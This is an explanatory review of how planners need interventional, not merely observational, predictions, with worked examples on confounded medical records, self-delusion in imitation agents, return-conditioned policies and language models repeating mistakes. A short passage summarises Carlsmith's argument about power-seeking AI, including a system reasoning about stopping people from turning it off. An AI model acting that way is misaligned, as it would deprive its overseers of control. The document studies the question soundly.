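# Interventional and Predictive World Models as a Basis for Planning

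## How does predicting what will happen differ from predicting what an action will do?

Planning means choosing an action by comparing what each available action would lead to. A chess player plans by working through the replies to each candidate move, and a doctor plans by comparing a patient's chances with and without a drug. Both need a way to predict an action's likely consequences. In artificial intelligence, this is usually called a world model, meaning whatever in a system lets it predict how its environment will develop. A world model can be a set of equations, a simulator, or patterns in a neural network's weights that nobody deliberately put there.

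Even an excellent prediction can be useless for choosing an action. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but forcing the needle back up will not prevent the storm, because the needle and the storm both depend on air pressure and neither affects the other. Someone who knows only that the two go together can pack an umbrella at the right time, but might also try to prevent the storm by moving the needle. This raises the question of whether a planner, human or machine, must know what its actions cause or can rely on knowing which things tend to occur together.

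### Seeing and doing

An observational prediction, written P(y | x), is the probability of an outcome y given that x was observed. An interventional prediction, written P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y given that something from outside makes x happen, regardless of what would otherwise have determined whether x happened.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which someone rolls two dice out of sight and announces only their sum and their difference. If the sum is two, both dice came up one, so the difference must be zero, and P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) = 1. But if the announcer decides to report a sum of two whatever the roll, the report doesn't change the dice. The difference is still zero one time in six, so P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) = 1/6.

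To calculate the interventional number in general, we have to state which things affect which. A causal graph is a diagram that shows this with arrows from causes to their direct effects, arranged so that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. In the dice game, each die has an arrow to the sum and an arrow to the difference, and there is no arrow between the sum and the difference.

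A confounder is a shared cause of an action and its outcome, and it makes the two correlate beyond any effect the action has. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training programme. People with more schooling or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and they are also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Comparing people who enrolled with people who did not therefore mixes the effect of the training with the effects of schooling and motivation.

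On the graph, an intervention is a small piece of surgery: delete every arrow that runs into x, set x to the chosen value, and leave the rest alone. The algebra follows the picture. A causal graph lets one write the probability of a whole state of affairs as a product with one factor for each variable, namely the probability of that variable given its direct causes (its "parents", pa):

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

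The truncated factorisation formula gives the joint distribution under do(x). It drops the factor for x, because x's usual causes no longer determine its value, and leaves the other factors unchanged. Any state in which x has a different value gets probability zero. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines a graph as causal if this formula gives the correct distribution for every possible intervention.

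The formula makes the substantial assumption that everything apart from x keeps working as before. It also requires the action to be clearly specified. Wang and colleagues give the effect of obesity on heart disease as an example where it isn't, since there are many ways to bring someone's weight above a threshold and no reason to think they all affect the heart in the same way. Analysing each person separately also fails when people affect each other, as with vaccines, where my neighbour's injection lowers my risk.

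### A treatment that looks harmful and helps

The difference can matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Half of the patients with a disease have a severe form and half have a mild one. Doctors know which form each patient has and treat mostly the severe cases.

| | Share whom doctors treat | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (half of patients) | 90% | 50% | 30% |
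| Mild (half of patients) | 10% | 90% | 80% |

Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients, 500 with severe cases and 500 with mild ones. They treat 450 of the severe cases, and 225 of those recover. Of the 50 severe cases left untreated, 15 recover. They treat 50 of the mild cases, and 45 of those recover. Of the 450 mild cases left untreated, 360 recover. In total, 270 of the 500 treated patients recover (54%), compared with 375 of the 500 untreated patients (75%). Someone who has records of only treatment and recovery, not severity, will find that the recovery rate is 21 percentage points higher among untreated patients.

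For the interventional prediction, write s for severity, x for treatment and y for recovery. Severity acts on both treatment and recovery, and treatment acts on recovery, so the full product is P(s) × P(x | s) × P(y | x, s). The middle factor describes the doctors' habits. Setting the treatment from outside deletes it, and adding up over the two levels of severity leaves:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) P(s)

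Treating everyone gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. Treating no one gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Judea Pearl, 2019) derives the same formula for a drug whose use and effect both depend on the patient's sex.

The observational figure of 54% is an average of the same recovery rates used for the intervention, 50% for severe cases and 90% for the rest, but with different weights. Nine in ten treated patients in the records are severe cases, so the observational average uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while the interventional average uses equal weights.

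A planner that compared the recovery rates in the records, 75% for untreated patients and 54% for treated ones, would withhold the treatment from everybody, even though it raises recovery by 20 points among the severe and 10 among the mild. The planner would expect 75% of its patients to recover, but only 55% would. More records of the same kind would only make the two rates more precise, and they were already correct. An insurance clerk who has to guess whether a past patient recovered, knowing only whether that patient had the treatment, should use those rates. The planner was wrong to use them to predict what would happen if it withheld the treatment from everybody.

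Records can also make a harmful action look helpful. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug for which the records show that 74% of those who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if no one did. Some patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps them but kills the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it when they see high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients show, so most people who take the drug were going to do well.

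### How planners keep score

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. With that drug, some policies do better than treating everyone or treating no one. The equations of Bareinboim and colleagues imply that about 47% of patients would survive if doctors treated all patients with high blood pressure and no others. That is more than under either blanket rule, and slightly more than the 44% who survive in the example, where the doctors follow a noisier version of the same rule.

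An agent's regret is how much worse it does than the best possible policy. In the first example, the best policy is to treat everyone, which yields 70%. The doctors achieve 64.5%, so their regret is 5.5 points. The planner that learned from the doctors' records and then withheld the treatment has a regret of 15 points, so it would have done better by copying the doctors.

When a task requires a sequence of actions, as in driving or chess, a planner also needs a transition function, which assigns a probability to each possible next state given the current state and action. The planner can chain these predictions to look several steps ahead.

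The last term is distribution shift, a change from training in the process that generates what the agent encounters. Richens and Everitt model many such shifts as interventions, which alter one mechanism in the environment and leave the others unchanged. A planner can cause a shift by starting to act. Before the takeover, nine-tenths of the untreated patients were mild cases. Afterwards more of them are severe, and recovery among the untreated drops from 75% to 55%, although neither the disease nor the drug has changed.

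### The ladder of causation

Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts questions about the world into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level, association, includes questions such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. The middle level, intervention, is about the effects of actions, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. The top level, counterfactuals, is about what would have happened in a given case had something been different, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argues that a model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels, but not necessarily those at higher ones. His example of an intervention is a shop doubling its price. The shop can't predict the result from its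 sales records unless it can reproduce the market conditions of an earlier price rise, because customers may otherwise react differently. Bareinboim and colleagues have since proved a general version of Pearl's claim about the levels for almost all causal models.

The upper two rungs are easy to confuse because both seem to involve "what if" questions. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly; you say heads, and lose. As actions, saying heads and saying tails have the same expected payoff, so the interventional effect of choosing one over the other is zero. But given that you said heads and lost, the coin must have landed tails, so saying tails would have won you $10,000.

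Experiments do not close this gap. They cannot determine, for example, whether treatment would have saved a severe patient who went untreated and did not recover. A perfect trial on severe patients would show that 50% recover with treatment and 30% without. If the treatment never harms anyone, the 30% who would recover without it are among the 50% who would recover with it. The remaining 20% come from the 70% who would not recover untreated, so her chance of being saved was 20/70, or about 29%. But if the treatment prevents recovery in everyone who would have recovered without it, all of the 50% come from that 70%, and her chance was 50/70, or about 71%. The trial results are consistent with both values and with any value in between.

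Someone deciding whether to treat the next severe patient doesn't need to settle this, because 50% is better than 30% under either explanation. A planner looking ahead has to compare interventional predictions, while counterfactuals matter more for assigning blame and explaining what went wrong. Some statisticians would do without counterfactuals. Philip Dawid's approach to causality, which Wang and colleagues describe in passing, uses only decisions, observations and consequences, not outcomes that nobody could observe. Those doubts about counterfactuals don't undermine the case for interventional predictions.

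### Three things called a predictive model

"A predictive model of the world" can mean any of three things. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) complain that the label "world model" now covers simulators, next-observation predictors, compressed representations of a scene and the implicit knowledge in large generative models, and so conflates quite different commitments. For planning, the important difference is how the action enters the prediction.

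A forecast may not include an action at all. A weather forecast gives the probability of tomorrow's state given today's, and a similar forecast for the hospital would be that 64.5% of patients will recover. That figure still depends on what the doctors do. In Kori and Russo's equations, a forecast without actions is an average over the actions that people in the records tended to take, here the doctors' rates of 90% and 10%. The forecast holds as long as the doctors keep acting this way, but a planner can't use it to compare actions.

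A model can instead describe how recorded actions and outcomes go together. This kind of model does take the action as an input, and here it returns 54% for "treated" and 75% for "untreated". It is easily mistaken for what a planner needs, because a planner can enter each available action, compare the results and pick the best. In this example, that procedure gives the wrong answer without any sign of error.

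The planner needs a model of what its own actions cause. For the hospital, that model returns 70% and 55%. It may look the same from outside as a model that only predicts what will happen, because both can be networks that take a state and an action and predict the next state. Kori and Russo give conditions under which the two also make the same predictions. Each action must be well defined and must sometimes occur in each state. In addition, either the actions in the data must have been assigned at random or the state must include every common cause of action and outcome. Otherwise, they write, the model's output is "only a predictive conditional".

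Both routes work for the hospital. If the doctors had tossed a coin for each patient, half of the treated group would have been severe cases, and the records would have shown 70% and 55%. Alternatively, if the records include severity, a model that takes it as part of the state will predict 50% against 30% for a severe patient and 90% against 80% for a mild one. These are correct interventional predictions, learned from the same doctors' decisions by the same statistical method. So whether a model is fit for planning can depend less on how it was trained than on how the actions in the data were chosen and what information the model is given.

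### Why the question arose

Much of the recent argument goes back to Pearl. In a 2018 paper, he wrote that machine learning systems worked almost entirely in a statistical mode, could not reason about interventions, and therefore could not be the basis for "strong AI", or human-level AI. In the version he published the next year, he called a grasp of cause and effect "necessary (though not sufficient)" for human-level intelligence. He argues mainly that no amount of passive observation yields interventional predictions by itself. But he accepts that a system can learn what interventions do by acting, as children do when they play with things and AI planners do when they try out the actions available to them.

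Richens and Everitt, researchers at Google DeepMind, point out that agents have since adapted to a wide range of tasks even though nobody gave them causal models. Either these agents adapt without causal knowledge, or they learned it implicitly during training.

This distinction also bears on which AI systems could be dangerous. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the argument that AI systems with badly chosen objectives might seek power over people and end up disempowering humanity. The argument applies only to systems with certain properties, including agentic planning, meaning that the system "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives" and "on the basis of models of the world".

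Carlsmith's explanation of that short wording specifies which kind of model he means. The system uses a model of the causal relationships between actions and outcomes to select actions whose outcomes rate highly, as a person does when planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. He includes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, but excludes thermostats and forest fires. He also excludes a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it does so to advance some objective of its own. He doesn't specify how the system must work internally, but it has to come close enough to planning with a causal model that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans that way.

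A further property, strategic awareness, explicitly requires the system's models to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the "causal upshot of gaining and maintaining different forms of ...". Carlsmith's test questions include what would happen if the system had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Both questions are about interventions, the middle rung of the ladder.

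The planner that withheld the treatment is a borderline case. It has an objective and a model, and it acts by comparing its options, so the short wording seems to cover it, but its model is inaccurate about the effects of its own actions. A system that was similarly mistaken about which actions lead to power would pursue power badly, or pursue the wrong things because it believed they led to power. Such a system might still be harmful, but it would be less competent than the adversary Carlsmith describes.

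## What goes wrong when a planner treats its own actions as evidence?

The hospital planner misread records of other people's actions, and a planner can make a related mistake about its own. A doctor's decision to treat a patient is evidence that the case is severe, because the doctor examined the patient first. If a machine gives the same treatment without examining anyone, its choice is not evidence of severity. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls it self-delusion when a system reads its own actions as though an informed expert had chosen them.

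The error can affect agents built in a common way. Developers train a sequence model, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items so far, on recordings of experts at work. The agent then predicts what the expert would do next and does it. A language model writes a reply word by word in much the same way. Developers can also have the model predict what people did in the runs that went well, and have the agent copy that. This leads to a different error, which can occur even when nothing is hidden and all the model's forecasts are correct.

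### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Ortega and colleagues imagine a model that learns from many records of this expert, which show only the box the expert opened and what was inside. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

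Now the model has to play. It has no information about where the prize is, so it opens a box at random, which is the best anyone could do without the expert's knowledge. Say it opens box 1. Let θ stand for the box with the prize and a for the box the player opens. If the model treats its choice as something it observed, Bayes' rule gives:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

In the denominator, 1 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1, and 0 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The model, having opened box 1, therefore predicts with probability 1 that the prize is there. It would have made the same prediction about box 2 if it had opened that box instead.

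On the causal graph, the location of the prize has an arrow to the expert's choice, because the expert knew the location, and both have arrows to what the player finds. Making the choice from outside deletes the arrow from location to choice. The expert's habits drop out of the calculation, and nothing remains in it that could change the probability of the location:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

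P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

This is the formula from the hospital example, with the location of the prize in place of severity.

The records alone aren't enough to determine which calculation applies. Suppose someone always waited for the player to choose a box and then put the prize in it. The records would look the same, but in this case opening any box would guarantee a prize. To give the right answer, the model must represent whether the prize is placed before or after the player chooses.

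### How losing can increase confidence

The delusion does no harm in a game with a single choice, since the model still picks a box as well as it can. It can do a lot of harm when the model has to choose again. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed gambling machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but is a little careless, pulling it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of this expert then plays twenty rounds without being told which arm is best.

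Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad arm as on the best one, so the probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the model also counts its own pull as evidence, it includes a second factor: the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if that arm is the best. The factor of six outweighs the factor of three, so the probability rises to 33%. After five losing pulls of arm 3 in a row, the probability would be 89%, when it should be about 0.1%.

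Ortega and colleagues print six short runs. In three of them, the model treated its past pulls as observations. In one of these it pulled a bad arm nineteen times out of twenty and won five times, in another it settled on a different bad arm, and in the third it happened to settle on the best one. In the other three runs, the model treated its pulls as interventions. Each time, it tried several arms and pulled the best one in at least four of the last five rounds. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows that the tendency isn't a matter of luck.

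To avoid the error, the agent should draw its next action from

P(next action | do(past actions), past observations)

so that its actions count only through their results. There is a simple way to follow this rule. The agent picks a hypothesis about the hidden facts at random, in proportion to the hypothesis's current probability, and does what the expert would do if it were true. Then it updates the probabilities on the result and repeats. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for problems like the five-armed machine. Ortega and colleagues derive it from the treatment of actions as interventions, and they note that under broad conditions it converges to the expert's policy.

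For a language model, the hidden facts include what the writers of its training text knew but didn't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper, doesn't know, and guesses "Maxwell". People who write that Maxwell is the author usually have a reason to, so once the guess is part of the text the model is continuing, the model may go on as though Maxwell really were the author. Ortega and colleagues warn that if the output ends up in a later training set, learning from it will only confirm the mistake.

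### Training that removes the delusion

The delusion occurs even in a model that predicts the expert perfectly, so more recordings of the expert won't help. Ortega and colleagues instead propose replacing the expert's actions in the training histories with the learner's own. Only the expert sees the hidden facts. At each step, the learner assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, then chooses and carries out its own action. The expert reveals what it would have done at that point, and the learner is penalized if it gave that action a low probability. The expert's answer is then discarded, and the environment responds to the learner's action.

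The learner chose its past actions without knowing the hidden facts, so those actions carry no information about them beyond what the learner had already seen. A learner that fits these histories well will not use its actions as clues, and with enough training its predictions match the interventional rule. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching because the learner is penalized according to what the expert would have done. It resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches. But DAgger addresses distribution shift, and its advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the delusion remains however good those predictions are.

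Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who can answer during training. If only recordings of the expert are available, the learner will eventually pick an action that the recorded expert didn't, and the recording can't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with the learner's action doesn't solve this, because the hidden facts may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

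Douglas and colleagues do without the expert by retraining the model on its own attempts. They tested this on a padlock with 15 switches, ten with the same correct settings in every game and five with random ones. The model first learned from experts who knew the whole code. It could learn the ten fixed settings but not the random ones. Because the experts always got those right, it also learned to expect the lock to open once someone had flipped the last switches. The researchers then let the model play, labelled its failures, and trained it further on the results. Their measure of delusion, which compares the model's probabilities for the lock opening with the true ones, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the retraining corrected its expectations without giving it the missing part of the code. The expert recordings still helped, since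 a model trained only on random play had an accuracy of 0.05%.

No delusion occurs if the model's inputs include what the expert saw. Once the location of the prize is visible, the choice of box adds no information about it, so the observational and interventional predictions agree. Rich observations can have nearly the same effect, since they can quickly identify the task and leave little room for error. Control engineers avoid the problem by leaving the controller out of the probability model and treating an action as a setting that selects a forecast. The action then has no probability of its own, so it can't serve as evidence.

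### Choosing by assuming success

A return-conditioned policy chooses actions by predicting what people did in recorded runs that had a given return, or total reward. For example, the user of Decision Transformer, a system from 2021, specifies a desired return, and the network predicts the next action from that return and the history so far. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this fails when results depend partly on chance.

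In their simplest example there are three actions, and the recorded players chose among them at random. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and another gamble does worse still. Suppose the user asks for a reward of 1. All the safe runs paid 1, and so did half of the runs with the −2.5 gamble, so among the runs that paid 1:

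P(safe | reward = 1) = (⅓ × 1) / (⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½) = ⅔

The other third of these runs were gambles that happened to win. A policy that copies the proportions will get an average reward of ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17, whereas always taking the safe action would give 1. More data would only make the estimate of two-thirds more precise. The policy also depends on how often the players chose each action. If they had gambled nine times as often as they took the safe action, gambles would make up 82% of the runs with a reward of 1, so the policy would gamble 82% of the time.

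The error in this example comes from predicting the action from the reward instead of the reward from the action. The model's forecasts are correct. The players acted at random, so no confounder links their actions to their rewards, and the average reward recorded after each action is the average reward that action would cause. A planner that predicted the reward of each action and chose the action with the highest would play safe every time.

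In the prize-or-frog game, by contrast, a model that predicts what the expert did in successful runs will open each box half the time. No other choice would be better, but the model will wrongly expect a prize. Treating the action as an intervention corrects that forecast. It would change nothing in the gambling example, because P(reward | action) and P(reward | do(action)) are already equal there. Ortega and colleagues count conditioning on a goal as a form of delusion when a task has hidden facts, since conditioning on the result then distorts the model's probabilities for those facts. The gambling example has no hidden facts, because the only unknown is the outcome of a future draw.

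In tasks with several steps, conditioning on success can also make a policy too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. If the recorded players picked at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a policy that copies the winners will start with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet this policy would always win if it started with a diamond, because every winner who did so went on to pick two more. It starts with a diamond less often because other players who did so made later mistakes that it would not make.

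Predicting the reward from the first card wouldn't help here, because in the records a quarter of the players who started with a diamond won, compared with half of those who started with a heart. A planner has to work out its own later moves before it can judge the first one. Retraining can also lead to the right first move, but more slowly. Douglas and colleagues prove that a policy which repeatedly learns from its own successful runs will converge to an optimal one, provided that the task is finite and ends in a win or a loss, and that the initial policy sometimes tries every action. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond would rise from one-third to one-half after one round of retraining, then to two-thirds and four-fifths after the next two.

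### Goals that don't depend on luck

Paster and colleagues prove a theorem about which goals a policy of this kind can reach reliably. Assume that the policy has unlimited data and copies exactly how the recorded players acted, given the history so far and given that their run reached a goal z. If z occurs in the data at all, the policy will reach it every time if and only if, at each step,

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, the run reaches z)

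In other words, knowing that a run will reach the goal must not help predict what the environment will do next. A reward of 1 fails this condition in the gambling example, because the gamble normally wins half the time but wins in every run with that reward. An earlier version of the theorem covered policies that use only the current state. Other researchers found a counterexample, and the corrected version requires a policy that uses the whole history.

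Paster and colleagues use this result to repair the method. Their system, ESPER, first sorts the recorded runs into groups. One network assigns each run a label, and another predicts the next state with the label as an extra input. Training favours labels that help to predict the players' actions and penalises labels that help to predict the next state, so a label can reflect how someone played but not how lucky they were. ESPER then averages the return within each group. Finally, it trains a policy to predict actions from the current state and this average, instead of each player's actual return. In the gambling example, there can be one group for each action. Only the safe group has an average of 1, so asking for 1 now produces the safe action.

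They tested ESPER on that example and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it has a 20% chance of failing to block the right-hand column. Half of the recorded games came from a player who only stacked pieces in that column. The other game was a shortened version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges sliding tiles while new ones appear at random. Among the methods they compared it with was CQL, which estimates the return from each action and takes the best. The highest possible average return is 1 in all three tasks.

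| Task | Return-conditioned policy | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (disputed by the paper's own text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for the return-conditioned policy is unreliable. Paster and colleagues report 0.80 in their results table but write elsewhere that the policy can't do better than 0.2, and a simpler network trained in the same way scored 0.24. The other two tasks are better evidence. In 2048, training on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned policy, as one would expect if the fault is in the method. CQL's perfect score on the gambling task also fits the diagnosis, since CQL predicts returns from actions.

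Earlier tests mostly didn't reveal the problem because they used tasks with little or no randomness, and without randomness an action sequence that worked once will work again. When Paster and colleagues ran both methods on tasks of this kind, with simulated walking and running robots, ESPER did about as well overall as the return-conditioned policy. ESPER's weaknesses are that it needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and that training its networks against each other can be sensitive to the training settings.

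### Copying the wrong cue

An imitator can fail even when it sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes. A second network of the same design, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out, drives well.

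The light is an effect of braking, and it predicts further braking only because drivers tend to keep their foot on the brake from one moment to the next. That pattern holds in recordings of the person's driving but breaks down when the network takes over, which is another case of a planner causing a distribution shift by starting to act.

The usual tests of prediction can favor the worse network, as another team found in a driving experiment set in a realistic video game. One network received the car's recent path as well as the current image, and another received only the image. The network with the extra information was better at predicting recorded driving that it hadn't trained on, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4. In the game Pong, de Haan and colleagues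 found the same pattern when they printed the player's previous action in a corner of the screen.

Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, run it with different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of trial runs. They also tried asking an expert what to do in situations where the network chose different actions depending on which inputs it used. This helped on the simple tasks but not on Atari games.

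The problem has persisted. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the common case where the misleading cue is the previous action, and proposes a remedy that doesn't require the learner to act during training. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup that is always next to a bowl, and may locate the cup by looking at the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to guide the imitator towards the right parts of the image.

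Causal confusion and self-delusion can both make an agent repeat its own actions, but they need different fixes. The driving network already receives the pedestrian in its input and needs to stop relying on the light. The model at the five-armed machine is missing information that the expert had, and ignoring some of its inputs won't provide that information.

### Language models that read their own mistakes

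Language models also tend to repeat what they have already done. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested models on choice problems like the five-armed machine, with histories in which one action appeared up to a hundred times in a row. The models tended to choose the most frequent action even when its rewards were low. Further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from the rewards, weakened this habit but didn't remove it.

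Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied what happens after a language-model agent calls a software tool incorrectly and gets an error message. Most agent programs leave both the failed call and the error in the transcript, on the assumption that the model will learn from them. Across six small models, including the failure in the transcript made the same call more likely. When the models chose among four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

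To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The text of the call accounted for 83% of the effect, and the report that it had failed made little difference. This resembles the five-armed machine, where the evidence from the pull itself outweighed the evidence from losing, but the cause may be simpler. Gumaan attributes the effect to language models' general tendency to copy text in their context, and the experiment doesn't show that the models infer any hidden fact from the call. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, but telling the models not to repeat themselves did not reduce it.

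*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) provides evidence from much larger models. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They edited the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, even those with over 200 billion parameters. With an error-free history, those large models were almost perfect at the same turn, so conversation length was not the main problem.

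This is close to self-delusion, but not the same. In text by people, earlier mistakes are a sign of a careless writer who will make more, so a model that continues the text in character will also make more. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the models drift towards a personality that makes errors. The experiment can't distinguish this from other ways earlier mistakes might interfere with a calculation.

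The effect disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports the same finding in its review of the field, along with a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the reasoning models were unaffected. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to do the task correctly rather than produce the most likely continuation of the text, which would fit Douglas and colleagues' finding that training a model on the results of its own actions reduces its delusions. Or the models may have worked out each answer afresh, since their earlier reasoning was no longer in the history and their new reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers.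 Deleting the history also helped the models that don't reason first, which shows that a model can stop being affected by its earlier mistakes without learning anything about causes.

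## When is prediction alone enough to choose well?

As the gambling example showed, observational predictions are sometimes all a planner needs, but people disagree about how often. The most modest claim is that they are enough when the choice doesn't affect the event being predicted. The most ambitious claim comes from a theory of rational choice in which conditional probabilities are always the right ones to use.

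### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. One person faces a drought and has to decide whether to invest in a rain dance, which is worth paying for only if dancing causes rain. Another sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The second person needs to know only the chance of rain, and it makes no difference whether that number comes from physics or from a barometer.

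Their formula separates the two needs. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, which they take as known. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action. Calculating it takes a forecast of Y, because an umbrella is worth more in the rain. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the action's effect on the outcome, and estimating it takes causal knowledge. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so this factor is zero and the choice requires only a forecast. If getting wet lowers π by 10 and carrying the umbrella lowers it by 1, carrying it is better whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. A rain dance has no value apart from the rain it might bring, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and the choice depends on whether dancing causes rain.

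Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who dies soon afterwards. Of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. The researchers trained a model on two-thirds of these patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Among the 10% whom the model rated riskiest, 24% died in that period. (For the riskiest 1%, the paper gives 56% in its text and 43.5% in its table.) They estimate that operating on eligible patients of medium risk instead of the riskiest 10% would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would live to benefit. This change would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

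People using the model need causal knowledge about surgery that the model doesn't contain. Surgery sometimes kills, so its effect on survival isn't exactly zero, and the researchers left out deaths in the first month for this reason. They also needed riskier patients not to benefit more than others from a new joint. To check this, they looked at doctor's visits, physical therapy and injections for joint pain, none of which varied significantly with predicted risk. They relied on medical research to establish that replacing a joint relieves pain, just as someone carrying an umbrella already knows that it keeps the rain off. In a pure prediction problem, then, somebody already knows the relevant causal effects, including that one particular effect is zero or close to it.

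It can be easy to miss that an action affects the outcome being predicted. Kleinberg and colleagues also list the decision whether to detain someone before trial, which depends on the chance that the person will commit a crime. But detention lowers that chance by limiting the person's opportunities. The example works only if the predicted outcome is what the person would do if released. That is an interventional prediction, and court records show the outcome only for people whom judges did release. Predicting which restaurants need a health inspection is closer to predicting rain to decide whether to take an umbrella, because the decision doesn't affect what is being predicted, at least until the owners work out what attracts inspectors and change their behaviour.

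### When the records include the reasons

Most planners act in order to change the outcome, so they can't set its dependence on the action to zero. Records of other people's actions may still be enough, provided that they include whatever those people were responding to. Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994) derives the basic fact. If pa stands for the direct causes of an action x, then

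P(y | do(x), pa) = P(y | x, pa)

Once we know the values of an action's direct causes, the forecast is the same whether the action came about in the usual way or someone forced it. A record of those causes is therefore enough for the planner, even if it omits other things that affect the outcome. For example, if a computer program chose the recorded actions, a log of all the program's inputs would be enough.

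Often nobody has recorded the direct causes, but other variables can do the same job. The back-door condition specifies which ones. A back-door path is a route on the causal graph between the action and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. Such a route can create a correlation that isn't an effect of the action. A set of variables Z satisfies the condition if Z contains nothing that the action affects, directly or indirectly, and Z blocks every back-door path. In that case,

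P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

which is the formula from the hospital example with Z in place of severity.

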